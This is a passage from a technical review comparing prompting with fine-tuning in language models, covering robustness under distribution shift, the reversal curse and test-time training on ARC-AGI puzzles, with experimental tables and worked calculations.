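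A small calculation illustrates why gradient steps can favour the shortcut. Suppose a model adds up two signals, $s = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$, and answers "yes" if $s$ is positive. The label $y$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The word-overlap signal $z_1$ is strong (2 or −2) and agrees with the label in 90% of training pairs. The meaning signal $z_2$ is weak (0.5 or −0.5) but always agrees. If both weights start at zero, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the logistic loss gives

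$$w_i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\text{average}(y\, z_i), \qquad w_1 = 0.8\,\eta, \qquad w_2 = 0.25\,\eta$$

Word overlap now moves the score by $1.6\,\eta$ and meaning by only $0.125\,\eta$, so the model is wrong whenever the two disagree. If pretraining had made the meaning signal as strong as the overlap signal, meaning would move the score by $2\,\eta$ and outweigh overlap.

Many more fine-tuning steps would also help the model with the weak signal, because it can fit the 10% of training pairs that break the pattern only by using meaning. But about 19% of random sets of 16 pairs contain no such exceptions, so nothing in them contradicts the shortcut. On this account, fine-tuning should generalise better with a better pretrained model, more steps and more varied examples.

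### OPT models on the same 16 examples

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion weights and the same pretraining data. They gave each model 16 labelled sentence pairs from RTE or MNLI, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and then tested it on HANS. A prompt could not hold many more pairs, since 32 from RTE exceed OPT's 2,048-token limit.

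For fine-tuning, they added a question mark to each pair and trained all the weights to predict "Yes" or "No" through the model's existing output layer, with 40 passes over the data. They repeated everything with ten random sets of examples. The table gives fine-tuning's average lead over prompting on HANS, in percentage points. This lead depends on whether one picks the checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that does best on the original dataset or on HANS.

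| Weights | RTE examples, picked on RTE | RTE examples, picked on HANS | MNLI examples, picked on MNLI | MNLI examples, picked on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Prompted models with up to 6.7 billion weights scored at or near chance on HANS. Fine-tuning has large leads in the middle of the table because it worked at sizes where prompting barely did. At 30 billion weights, prompting began to work, scoring 60.5% on HANS with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. Fine-tuning has no lead at that size if the checkpoint is chosen without using HANS results.

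Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion weights on both the original data and HANS, but their averages only partly support this. On MNLI itself, the prompted model was 6 points ahead, and on RTE the two were within a point of each other. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning is much better at medium sizes and roughly level with prompting at the largest.

The same experiment reproduces the older impression that prompting holds up better under shift if the fine-tuned model is much smaller. With examples from RTE, the prompted 30-billion-weight model beat a fine-tuned 350-million-weight model on HANS by 9 points, but it lost to a fine-tuned 6.7-billion-weight model by 2. Mosbach and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison by Si and colleagues for this mismatch in size. That comparison tested GPT-3 against RoBERTa-large, which has about one five-hundredth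 as many weights and was fine-tuned on the full training set.

GPT-3 still did well through prompting alone. Mosbach and colleagues quote scores of 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS, both higher than those of the prompted 30-billion-weight OPT. They expect their findings to hold for larger models but lacked the resources to run one, so the question remains open at GPT-3's scale.

Choosing checkpoints on HANS also favours fine-tuning. Accuracy on HANS fluctuated heavily during some training runs, and a few runs changed abruptly after about 75 steps. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 labelled HANS pairs were enough to identify the good checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model. But that is about three times as many pairs as the 16 used for training, and the extra pairs could instead be used for training or, in part, put in the prompt.

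Going from 16 to 128 examples improved the larger fine-tuned models on both the original dataset and HANS, while the smallest models improved on the original dataset but remained poor on HANS. This fits the calculation above, in which more examples help most when the meaning signal is already strong. Utama and colleagues found instead that more examples made RoBERTa-large rely more on such heuristics, and Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to that model's small size.

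The pattern was similar for Pythia, another family of open models. On HANS, fine-tuning on RTE beat prompting by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 points at 12 billion, but there was no difference at 2.8 billion. A third task, recognising duplicate questions, gave no useful comparison because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

### An invented language with exact rules

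With English datasets, it is hard to tell how far the test data is from the training data, and a model may have seen the test data in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues avoid both problems by using invented languages. In their main language, every string consists of digits and is generated by a hierarchy of rules, most of which offer two equally likely choices.

The lowest level has three kinds of group. The first is 123 or 31, the second is 65 or 645, and the third is 987 or 87. The next level joins one group of each kind, in a permitted order, into a block such as 65 987 123. Higher rules arrange five or eight blocks into a string. A five-block string involves 23 choices, so its probability is $0.5^{23}$, about one in eight million.

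The models got only example strings, without instructions. For prompting, Ghosh and colleagues joined the strings with separators such as semicolons. For fine-tuning, they trained on the same strings for up to 50 passes and kept the best. The score is the ROC-AUC for telling correct strings from near misses, which were made by adding, deleting or replacing one digit so that the string breaks the rules. Guessing scores 0.5.

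Ghosh and colleagues prefer this test because the probability that a model assigns to a correct string isn't comparable between methods. A prompt changes the input and fine-tuning changes the weights, and either can lower the loss on both correct and incorrect strings. They criticize Mosbach and colleagues' study for the same reason, but the objection seems weak there because that study also made its comparison within one model, scoring whether the right label got more probability than the wrong one.

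Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more. With at most 32 strings in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral families scored 0.78, Llama 2 scored 0.77 and Llama 3 scored only 0.59. Model size predicted these scores poorly, and Mistral's 7-billion-weight model did better than its 12-billion-weight one. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models of about 7 billion weights, though prompting came close in Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 2.

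Replacing the digits with tokens the models had barely seen in pretraining hurt prompting much more than fine-tuning, even though the grammar was the same. A prompted model has to rely on what it learned about each symbol in pretraining, while fine-tuning can change that.

Ghosh and colleagues moved away from the training language by changing its bottom-level rules one at a time, keeping the earlier changes. The first change turned 123 into 132, the second 65 into 56, and the third 987 into 879. Each model learned the original language and then had to tell correct strings of the changed language from near misses. Fine-tuning lost its advantage on the changed languages, and both methods did well only on the language with one rule changed.

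This is a severe test, because even one changed rule affects nearly every string. A string has five or eight chances to use the changed rule, so about 98% of strings in the nearest language contain at least one 132. The models also saw no examples of the new language. A model that has learned that 123 is correct should assign 132 a low probability, so low scores on distant languages may partly reflect how well it learned the first one. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning's extra skill didn't transfer to changed rules. It is weak evidence about which method adapts better when given examples of the new language, as is usual in few-shot learning.

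### Prompting when the test inputs drift

Drift in the inputs is a milder shift because the rule linking input to answer stays the same. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, studied it with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The tasks include deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a list of moves leads through a maze.

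A small probabilistic program generated the inputs for each task. De Wynter changed its probabilities to make the test inputs drift further from the examples in the prompt, in four steps from 0 to 0.85. Drift is the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities. The table gives accuracy averaged over models, tasks and numbers of examples, and the change in accuracy with each step.

| Prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Change per step of drift (points) |
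|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 43 | −0.4 |
| Examples and a description of the task | 53 | −0.5 |
| Examples and a description improved by the model itself | 52 | −0.5 |
| Examples with worked steps (chain of thought) | 46 | −1.4 |
| Worked steps replaced with random words | 23 | 0.0 |

Prompts with worked steps lost the most accuracy, nearly 6 points over the whole range. GPT-4o accounted for much of this, losing 2.7 points per step. The variation between settings was larger than the average effect. de Wynter suggests that worked steps tie the model more closely to the kind of input it has just seen. These prompts also gave the best result on four of the nine tasks, so they had more accuracy to lose.

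Stable accuracy under shift does not by itself show that a method is robust. Random words, in the bottom row, gave the most stable accuracy in the table because accuracy was so low to begin with. The examples-only prompt has a similar problem, since with two examples the models often answered in the wrong format, which counted as errors. Effective robustness can mislead in the same way when used to choose a method.

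De Wynter did not fine-tune the language models, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning would have worked better under drift. It compares prompting with small conventional models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, each trained from scratch on 2,000 examples. On reversed strings, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 72%, while the best prompt averaged 61%. On counting zeros, a small neural network scored 95%, while the best prompt averaged 80%. De Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so 95% was the highest possible score. Drift also lowered the conventional models' scores, except on counting zeros.

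Prompting doesn't rule out shortcuts either. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) used syntax tests to examine whether prompted models work out the structure of a task or rely on surface features. As the title indicates, the results were mixed.

### What the two methods leave inside the network

Two methods can reach the same accuracy and still generalise differently, because many rules fit the same examples. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, which can be drawn as a point on a grid. The model had to label each point with the nonsense word "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a straight line it fell.

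The model received up to 200 examples per label, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, in the same order. The two methods learned at similar speeds and had similar accuracy over all 10,000 points, but they made different mistakes. Prompting was biased towards a diagonal boundary, as if the model were labelling points by which of the two numbers was larger. The prompted model's boundary was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. With few examples, the prompted model also tended to give a point the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. Fine-tuning also favoured some angles, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker.

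The order of the examples could make prompting fail completely. When the two labels strictly alternated, the model gave every new point the next label in the sequence, regardless of its numbers, even when the point's correct label was in the prompt. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Confavreux and colleagues then measured how similar the network's internal activations were for different inputs. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers had collapsed into two opposite clusters, one for each label. After prompting, they still varied with the particular numbers in the input. Fine-tuning had suppressed information that was not needed to predict the label. The collapse grew with further training, even after accuracy had levelled off, and it also appeared in Qwen3.

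This could explain why a fine-tuned model is fragile in some tests and robust in others. If the network collapses onto the feature that determines the answer, changing irrelevant details of the input should do no harm, but if it collapses onto word overlap, it has little else to use when overlap is misleading. This is only a hypothesis, because Confavreux and colleagues did not test shifted data, and they note that their evidence linking activations to behaviour is correlational.

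Fine-tuning only a LoRA adapter made the collapse milder. In question answering, however, Awadalla and colleagues found that such methods were no more robust than fine-tuning all the weights, which also counts against a simple version of this explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size accounts for much of the disagreement. Mosbach and colleagues point out that Awadalla and colleagues prompted models with up to 175 billion weights but fine-tuned none with more than 1.5 billion. Awadalla and colleagues found that size made little difference to the robustness of fine-tuned models, but in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models did well on HANS only above 1.5 billion weights. Size is only a rough stand-in for the quality of pretraining, as the Mistral models' results on the invented language show.

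With more training examples, robustness fell between 16 and 1,024 examples in one study and rose between 16 and 128 in the other, partly because the studies measured different things. Mosbach and colleagues report accuracy on the shifted data. The other study reports effective robustness, which subtracts what a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score would achieve on that data. Effective robustness can therefore fall while accuracy on the shifted data rises, as in the example with scores of 55 and 67.

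The type of shift also matters. Moving from Wikipedia to product reviews changes the text, but most useful reading skills still apply, and a model that changes little from its pretrained state does well. HANS keeps the task but reverses a correlation, so any learner that relied on it does worse, whether the correlation came from 16 examples or from pretraining. In the invented languages, the correct answers change. On MNLI, where Ghosh and colleagues changed only the genre of the text, fine-tuning kept its lead.

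How a model is fine-tuned can change the result. The usual method for SQuAD adds a new output layer, trained from scratch to mark where the answer starts and ends. Awadalla and colleagues found that models trained on a few examples were more robust if they kept their original output layer and generated the answer as text. Mosbach and colleagues also got better overall results by keeping the original output layer than by adding a new classifier. Training LoRA weights instead of the whole model made little difference in either study.

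Ghosh and colleagues also consider the two to five passes over the data that Awadalla and colleagues used for fine-tuning too few. This is a fair criticism of training on 16 examples, where five passes amount to a few gradient steps. It matters less for models trained on all of SQuAD, which has tens of thousands of questions, so too little training is unlikely to explain why those models lost so much of their lead on other text.

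## New facts in the prompt and in the weights

In the invented languages, the rules changed between training and test. Fine-tuning can also fail when the facts stay the same and only the form of the question changes. A model trained on "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A", a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. For example, a model that has learned by fine-tuning that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* may be unable to name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, though it can when the training sentence is in its prompt.

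Most experiments on this question compare prompting with ordinary fine-tuning rather than MAML, and their prompts contain facts to reason from rather than demonstrations of a task.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, so that these people could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They wrote 30 facts with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…"), 30 with the description first, and another 30 in both orders, as examples that such facts can be reversed. They wrote each fact in 30 paraphrases, fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this, and then tested it on new questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

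| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% score is lower partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names. On reversed questions, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the dataset, so it had not learned even a weak version of the reverse fact.

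The result was the same with other model sizes, other training settings and the Llama models, and when the dataset was expanded from 3,000 to 40,000 documents. The consistency that researchers attribute to gradient descent does not help here, because extra sentences in the same order still never require the model to produce a name from a description.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. These figures understate the gap, because the second question covered only the pairs that GPT-4 had got right the first time. This is still weaker evidence than the results for invented celebrities, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. When a prompt contains "A is B", GPT-4 easily infers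 "B is A".

### The same dataset, read or trained on

Lampinen and colleagues tested this contrast in a controlled comparison. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same data in two ways, either by fine-tuning on it or by putting all of it in the prompt before each question, except that for their largest dataset the prompt held only an eighth of the documents. The questions were multiple choice, and they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

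Besides the invented celebrities, they used 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as femp and glon. Each comparison appeared in ten training texts with different opening words. Another dataset tested syllogisms, in which the model has to combine two facts, such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". The largest dataset described a hierarchy of 110 categories in short encyclopedia-style articles. It kept the structure of a real-world hierarchy but used nonsense words, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, so the model could not answer from what it already knew.

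Prompting got nearly all the reversed questions about the celebrities right, and fine-tuning got almost none. Fine-tuning was close to chance on reversals of the nonsense comparisons, and prompting was better but far from perfect. Prompting also did better on syllogisms and on both kinds of inference in the hierarchy.

The nonsense words seem to explain part of the drop in prompting's scores. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, prompting did much worse on the same facts. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar with invented languages, where rare symbols hurt prompting more than fine-tuning. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that open models often fail to use new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their internal activations encode those meanings. The best closed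 reasoning models they tested were also unreliable at this.

Model size matters as well. With Flash-8B, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on the hierarchy's syllogisms.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with a new procedure instead of new facts. The model had to transform formulas using made-up rules that resemble differentiation, such as turning $b^x$ into $x^b$. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but its performance hardly changed as the number grew, while fine-tuning kept improving.

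### Wider webs of facts and held-out categories

Fine-tuning got some reversals right on the hierarchy, although it had failed on isolated comparisons. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, where they distinguish two kinds of reversal. In a "strict" reversal, the model can reach the answer only by turning the original sentence around. In a "non-strict" one, it can also get there by chaining other facts that it learned in the forward direction. An interlinked hierarchy contains many such chains, while a list of celebrities contains none.

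The way the test is scored may also matter. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on the invented celebrities, the nonsense comparisons and the hierarchy. The model scored near 0% on reversals in all three. It had to produce the right word, which is harder than ranking that word above a few alternatives, and it was probably much smaller than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

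Prompting barely helped with some categories for which the training documents gave only one fact, the larger category they belonged to, and left the model to work out everything else. Answering questions about these categories probably requires the model to find one mention in a very long prompt and combine it with facts scattered elsewhere. Lampinen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to "several types of inferences".

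### Fine-tuning on the model's own inferences

Since the model can draw these inferences from text in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write them down and added them to the fine-tuning data. They used two kinds of prompt. In one, they gave the model a single sentence and asked for everything that follows from it. For example, given "trillips are taller than zax", the model should write that zax are shorter than trillips. In the other, they gave it the entire dataset and asked for the consequences of one particular document.

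Fine-tuning on the expanded dataset beat plain fine-tuning on every kind of inference, and often beat prompting too. The improvement also appeared in Flash-8B, where prompting was weaker. Prompts that used the entire dataset generally gave the best inferences, but not by much.

Making each added sentence a separate training example helped. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a sentence it can already predict from the text just before it. If "zax are shorter than trillips" directly follows the original statement, for example, the loss is small and the weights hardly change.

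The added sentences are derived by logic alone, so they contain no new information, but they give the model new things to predict, such as "zax" before "trillips". Training takes more compute because the model has to reread the whole dataset for every document it expands and then train on a longer dataset.

Writing out reasoning did not always help. For the made-up differentiation rules, adding a correct description of each formula's type improved fine-tuning on eight examples but helped much less with four. Descriptions that the model wrote itself did not produce a similar improvement.

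### Does the remedy carry over to new facts?

Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of them had worked on the earlier paper, so this is not an independent replication. The test was harder because the model had to list every correct answer instead of choosing among options. The researchers built two hierarchies of 350 categories each, fine-tuned the model on both, and added inferences for the first one only.

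On the second hierarchy, the model trained on inferences did no better than the one trained without them. It had learned the additional statements but not how to reverse facts in general. Even its gains on strict reversals in the first hierarchy probably came from training sentences that matched the test questions exactly. Inferences therefore have to be generated for every new fact, which takes more computation as the data grows.

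They propose instead to use compute when the question arrives. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, to train the fine-tuned model to recall relevant facts in a chain of thought before answering. This helped about as much on the second hierarchy as on the first. On syllogisms in the first hierarchy, it did about as well as having the whole dataset in the prompt.

Strict reversals remained hard. On the invented celebrities, plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question, and the reasoning model did better but still fell well short of prompting. It found correct answers by searching through the names it had learned. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled one invented person after another (an architect, a hoverboard racer, an author) and checked whether each one's description matched. Each check goes from name to description, the direction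 it trained on. This works only if the right name comes up and the model remembers that person's description correctly, so accuracy on a single attempt was low.

### Why one direction does not give the other

The simplest explanation is the training objective. When a model trains to predict the next word of "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the gradient raises the probability of the film given the director, but the loss has no term for the probability of the director given the film. The problem disappears when the sentence is in the prompt, because the model can attend to both names at once.

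Changing the training objective helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one reversal task for GLM, a model whose pretraining involves filling in blanks, against 0% for Llama. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two alternative objectives. In one, the model fills in blanks using the words on both sides, as BERT does. In the other, the model still predicts the next word, but a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out comes before the full version. For each objective, they then ran a version that never hid the first-named entity, so the model never had to recover it from the rest of the sentence.

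| Dataset | Fill in the blanks | Next word, after a blanked-out copy | Either, with the first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals, models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Even the successful models seem to store the two directions separately. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and certain others. If the directions are stored separately, these objectives teach the reverse fact as a second item to remember, much as adding inferences to the data does. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to all text, training on it both forwards and backwards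 while keeping names intact.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that reversal failures come mostly from word order, not from a failure to learn that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families, some of which were described only by statements like "A is the father of B". Asked for the son of A, the best models answered B more than 95% of the time, so they had learned the inverse relation. They did much worse when the question started from B, the name that came second in training. Diffusion models, which do not generate text from left to right, showed no such drop.

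The experiments also show that changing the training data can improve one way of learning while weakening the other. With 2,000 training families, the models drew inferences well from facts in their weights but almost never from facts about new people in the prompt. With more families, their accuracy at inference from the prompt rose above 95% when completing a sentence, while their accuracy at inference from the weights eventually fell below 5%. One likely reason is that the models had far more names to memorise.

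Left-to-right prediction cannot fully explain why models fail to reverse facts, however. Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that standard left-to-right transformers do learn to reverse facts when each person is a single symbol with its own learned vector, instead of a name made of several tokens. The models were trained on some facts in both directions and tested on the reverse of others that had appeared in only one. Their mean reciprocal rank on the test questions was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. Wang and Sun suggest that an ordinary model represents a person one way when it reads the name and another way when it is about to produce it, and that nothing in training links the two representations.

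The results of a simple change to the training data support the idea that the obstacle is not fundamental. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, 2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that contained no reversed facts. This raised the share of reversed questions that a model with 1 billion weights answered correctly from almost none to 50%.

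Their explanation concerns which solution gradient descent prefers when several fit the data. In a one-layer transformer, it tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and is low when the rows resemble each other. A simplified case with one couple shows the effect. Let the columns stand for the person in the question (Alice, then Bob) and the rows for the possible answers in the same order. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower-left entry to 1, and $x$ is the score for answering "Alice" when the question is about Bob:

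$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and, with the identity sentences,} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has norm $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The second has norm $\sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, which falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$, so the smallest solution includes the reverse fact. The relation in the question ("husband" or "wife") then determines which of the two names is the answer. The full proof assumes that the vectors for the two relations are exact opposites, which is at best roughly true of real models.

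Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure of meta-learning. Web text often states the same fact in both orders, so a good meta-learner would come to expect the reverse of any fact it trains on. Zhang and colleagues meta-trained Llama 3.2 to make a gradient step imitate a prompt, and they tried to teach this expectation directly. Their outer loop used 5,000 invented facts, each with a question in the reverse direction. After this training, the model could take one gradient step on a new fact and answer reversed questions much better than before, though not as well as questions in the original order.

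However, the outer loop trained on the same kind of question that the test contained. The method also worked less well when the model had to learn several texts at once. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the meta-trained model no longer outperformed the ordinary one after an update on 16 passages, scoring 39.6% against 42.6%. Meta-training on 16 passages at a time raised the score to only 46.6%.

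## Abstract puzzles and gradient steps at test time

ARC-AGI changes the whole task with every puzzle, whereas the reversal tests changed the form of a question but kept the facts. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. Small language models do much better on these puzzles when they are trained on the examples with gradient steps as well as given them in the prompt, but stronger models with frozen weights have since overtaken them.

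### A puzzle in words

A puzzle consists of two to seven pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by one to three new inputs. Each grid has at most 30 by 30 squares and ten colours. The solver has two attempts to produce the output for each new input and must get every square right.

In an invented puzzle of the same style, every input is a black grid with some red and some blue squares. In the output, the blue squares stay in place, and each red square drops straight down until it lands on the bottom edge or another square. Most people would see this rule after two or three pairs, but only if the pairs are informative. If no red square had a blue one below it, a rule that lets red squares fall through blue ones would fit just as well.

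A prompted language model receives the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and continues the text with the missing grid. On the 400 public test puzzles of the original ARC-AGI, GPT-4o solved 9.0% this way.

### Building training data from the puzzle itself

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) briefly trained a language model on each puzzle before it answered. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 models on a large set of synthetic puzzles to teach them the format and some typical rules. The rest of the procedure starts over for each test puzzle.

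The only labelled data for a new puzzle are its own demonstrations. If there are $K$ of them, holding out the $j$-th gives a small few-shot task whose answer is known:

$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k, y_k)\}_{k \neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big)$$

Three demonstrations give six prompts, because any of the three pairs can be held out and the other two can appear in either order. Akyürek and colleagues then applied the same transformation to every grid in a prompt, using one of 20 that include rotations, mirror images and enlargements, and also shuffled the colours. Rotating the invented puzzle a quarter turn clockwise gives a valid new puzzle in which red squares slide to the left. The team used at most 250 prompts per puzzle.

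Training on these prompts changes only a LoRA adapter, which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $B$ has 128 columns and $A$ has 128 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has about 1 million weights and the frozen matrix has 16.8 million. The adapter covers parts of the attention and feed-forward layers. The loss counts errors on the held-out output and on every demonstration output except the first, because nobody could infer the rule before seeing one pair. Two passes in batches of two take at most 250 gradient steps. The adapter is useful for only one puzzle, and the next puzzle starts from the same base weights.

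The model solves several versions of the puzzle (rotated, flipped or with the demonstrations in another order), and the program turns each answer back to the original orientation. A first vote keeps the three most frequent answers for each transformation, and a second vote across all transformations picks the two to submit. Voting helps because a correct answer tends to recur across versions, while mistakes vary. Its score came close to that of a hypothetical method that always picks the right answer when it is among the candidates.

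Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or seven minutes per puzzle.

### Prompting, gradient steps and both

Akyürek and colleagues compared versions of the method on 80 of the public puzzles, using a model with 1 billion weights. They also compared them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult text tasks, using a model with 8 billion weights and ten labelled examples per task. For the middle row, they trained the model on one input-output pair at a time, without other demonstrations as context. This is the closest they came to testing gradient steps alone.

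| Method | ARC-AGI puzzles solved, out of 80 | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt, weights frozen | about 5 | 50.5 |
| Gradient steps on single pairs | 18 | 51.5 |
| Gradient steps on few-shot prompts, then prompting | 29 | 57.8 |

(The paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages, but its other comparisons treat 29 as a number of puzzles.)

On BIG-Bench Hard, prompting and gradient steps on single pairs scored within a point of each other, much as prompting and ordinary fine-tuning had tied in Chen and colleagues' five-shot tests. Combining prompting with the gradient steps added about seven points, so the two seem to contribute different things. This comparison is cleaner than the one on ARC-AGI because the model had no preliminary training on similar tasks. On ARC-AGI, the preliminary fine-tuning on synthetic puzzles may have made the gradient steps more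 effective.

The transformations may partly explain why a model trained on few-shot prompts does better. After training on rotated copies of the invented puzzle, the model has seen red squares fall down, left, right and up. A single input grid doesn't show which direction applies, but the demonstrations in the prompt do. The gradient steps can therefore teach the general rule that red squares slide until something blocks them, and the model can get the direction from the prompt. The transformations can't be the whole explanation, because the few-shot format also did better on BIG-Bench Hard, which had none.

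Without the transformations, the ARC-AGI model solved only 13 of the 80 puzzles. With one adapter shared across all puzzles, it solved only 22, presumably because puzzles that look alike but have different rules pull the weights in conflicting directions. But sharing an adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard, where a plain-language instruction identifies each task.

On all 400 public puzzles, the method raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. The second figure also includes the voting, so some of the gain may not come from gradient steps. Starting from another group's model fine-tuned for ARC-AGI gave 53.0%, and adding that group's program-writing system gave about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles, which Akyürek and colleagues attribute to a possible distribution shift between the two sets.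 They had also chosen the learning rate and the number of passes using 80 of the public puzzles, which would bias the public score upward.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) trained a new adapter on each puzzle's demonstrations, then repeated the training as a control, using demonstrations with the same layout but wrong outputs. With the wrong outputs, the gain vanished and accuracy was 2%. The adapter was evidently learning the rule from the examples, not only getting used to the format.

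The benefit on BIG-Bench Hard varied by task. Twelve of the 27 tasks improved by at least two points, and two got worse by at least two. The largest gains came on tasks with strict patterns, such as closing brackets in the right order. The score for evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that this task needs step-by-step working, which training on answers alone does not teach, and that it appeared often in the pretraining data.

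### MAML's inner loop without the outer loop

Test-time training of this kind has the same inner loop as MAML, with more steps and fewer trainable weights. But Akyürek and colleagues trained their base models to do well on synthetic puzzles without any update, whereas MAML would have trained them to do well after the update. Their method also relies on the demonstrations in the prompt, so it adds gradient steps to a model that already learns from context. The same change made Xiong and colleagues' agents adapt to unfamiliar goals.

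Two of their results suggest that the missing outer loop matters. In both, the score before adaptation poorly predicted the score after it, as in the one-weight example of MAML. Base models fine-tuned on different mixtures of synthetic puzzles scored about the same before test-time training but differed considerably after it, and the mixture without puzzles written by a language model ended up ahead of the full one. The model with 3 billion weights beat the one with 1 billion before test-time training, but the two tied afterwards.

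Few systems of this kind have an outer loop, probably because it would have to differentiate through as many as 250 steps for every training puzzle.

### Restoring the outer loop for long texts

Tandon and colleagues do include the outer loop, in a language model that learns from a long text as it processes it. A transformer with full attention stores a record of every earlier token and searches all of it for each new one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Their model attends only to the last 8,000 or so tokens, so anything it retains from further back has to be in its weights.

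The model reads in chunks of about 1,000 tokens and predicts every token in the chunk from what precedes it. It then takes one gradient step on its average error. If $\ell_i(W)$ is the average loss on the $i$-th chunk and $W_0$ the starting weights, then

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 steps. The outer loop chooses the starting weights by minimising the average loss over the $n$ chunks of each training text:

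$$\min_{W_0}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

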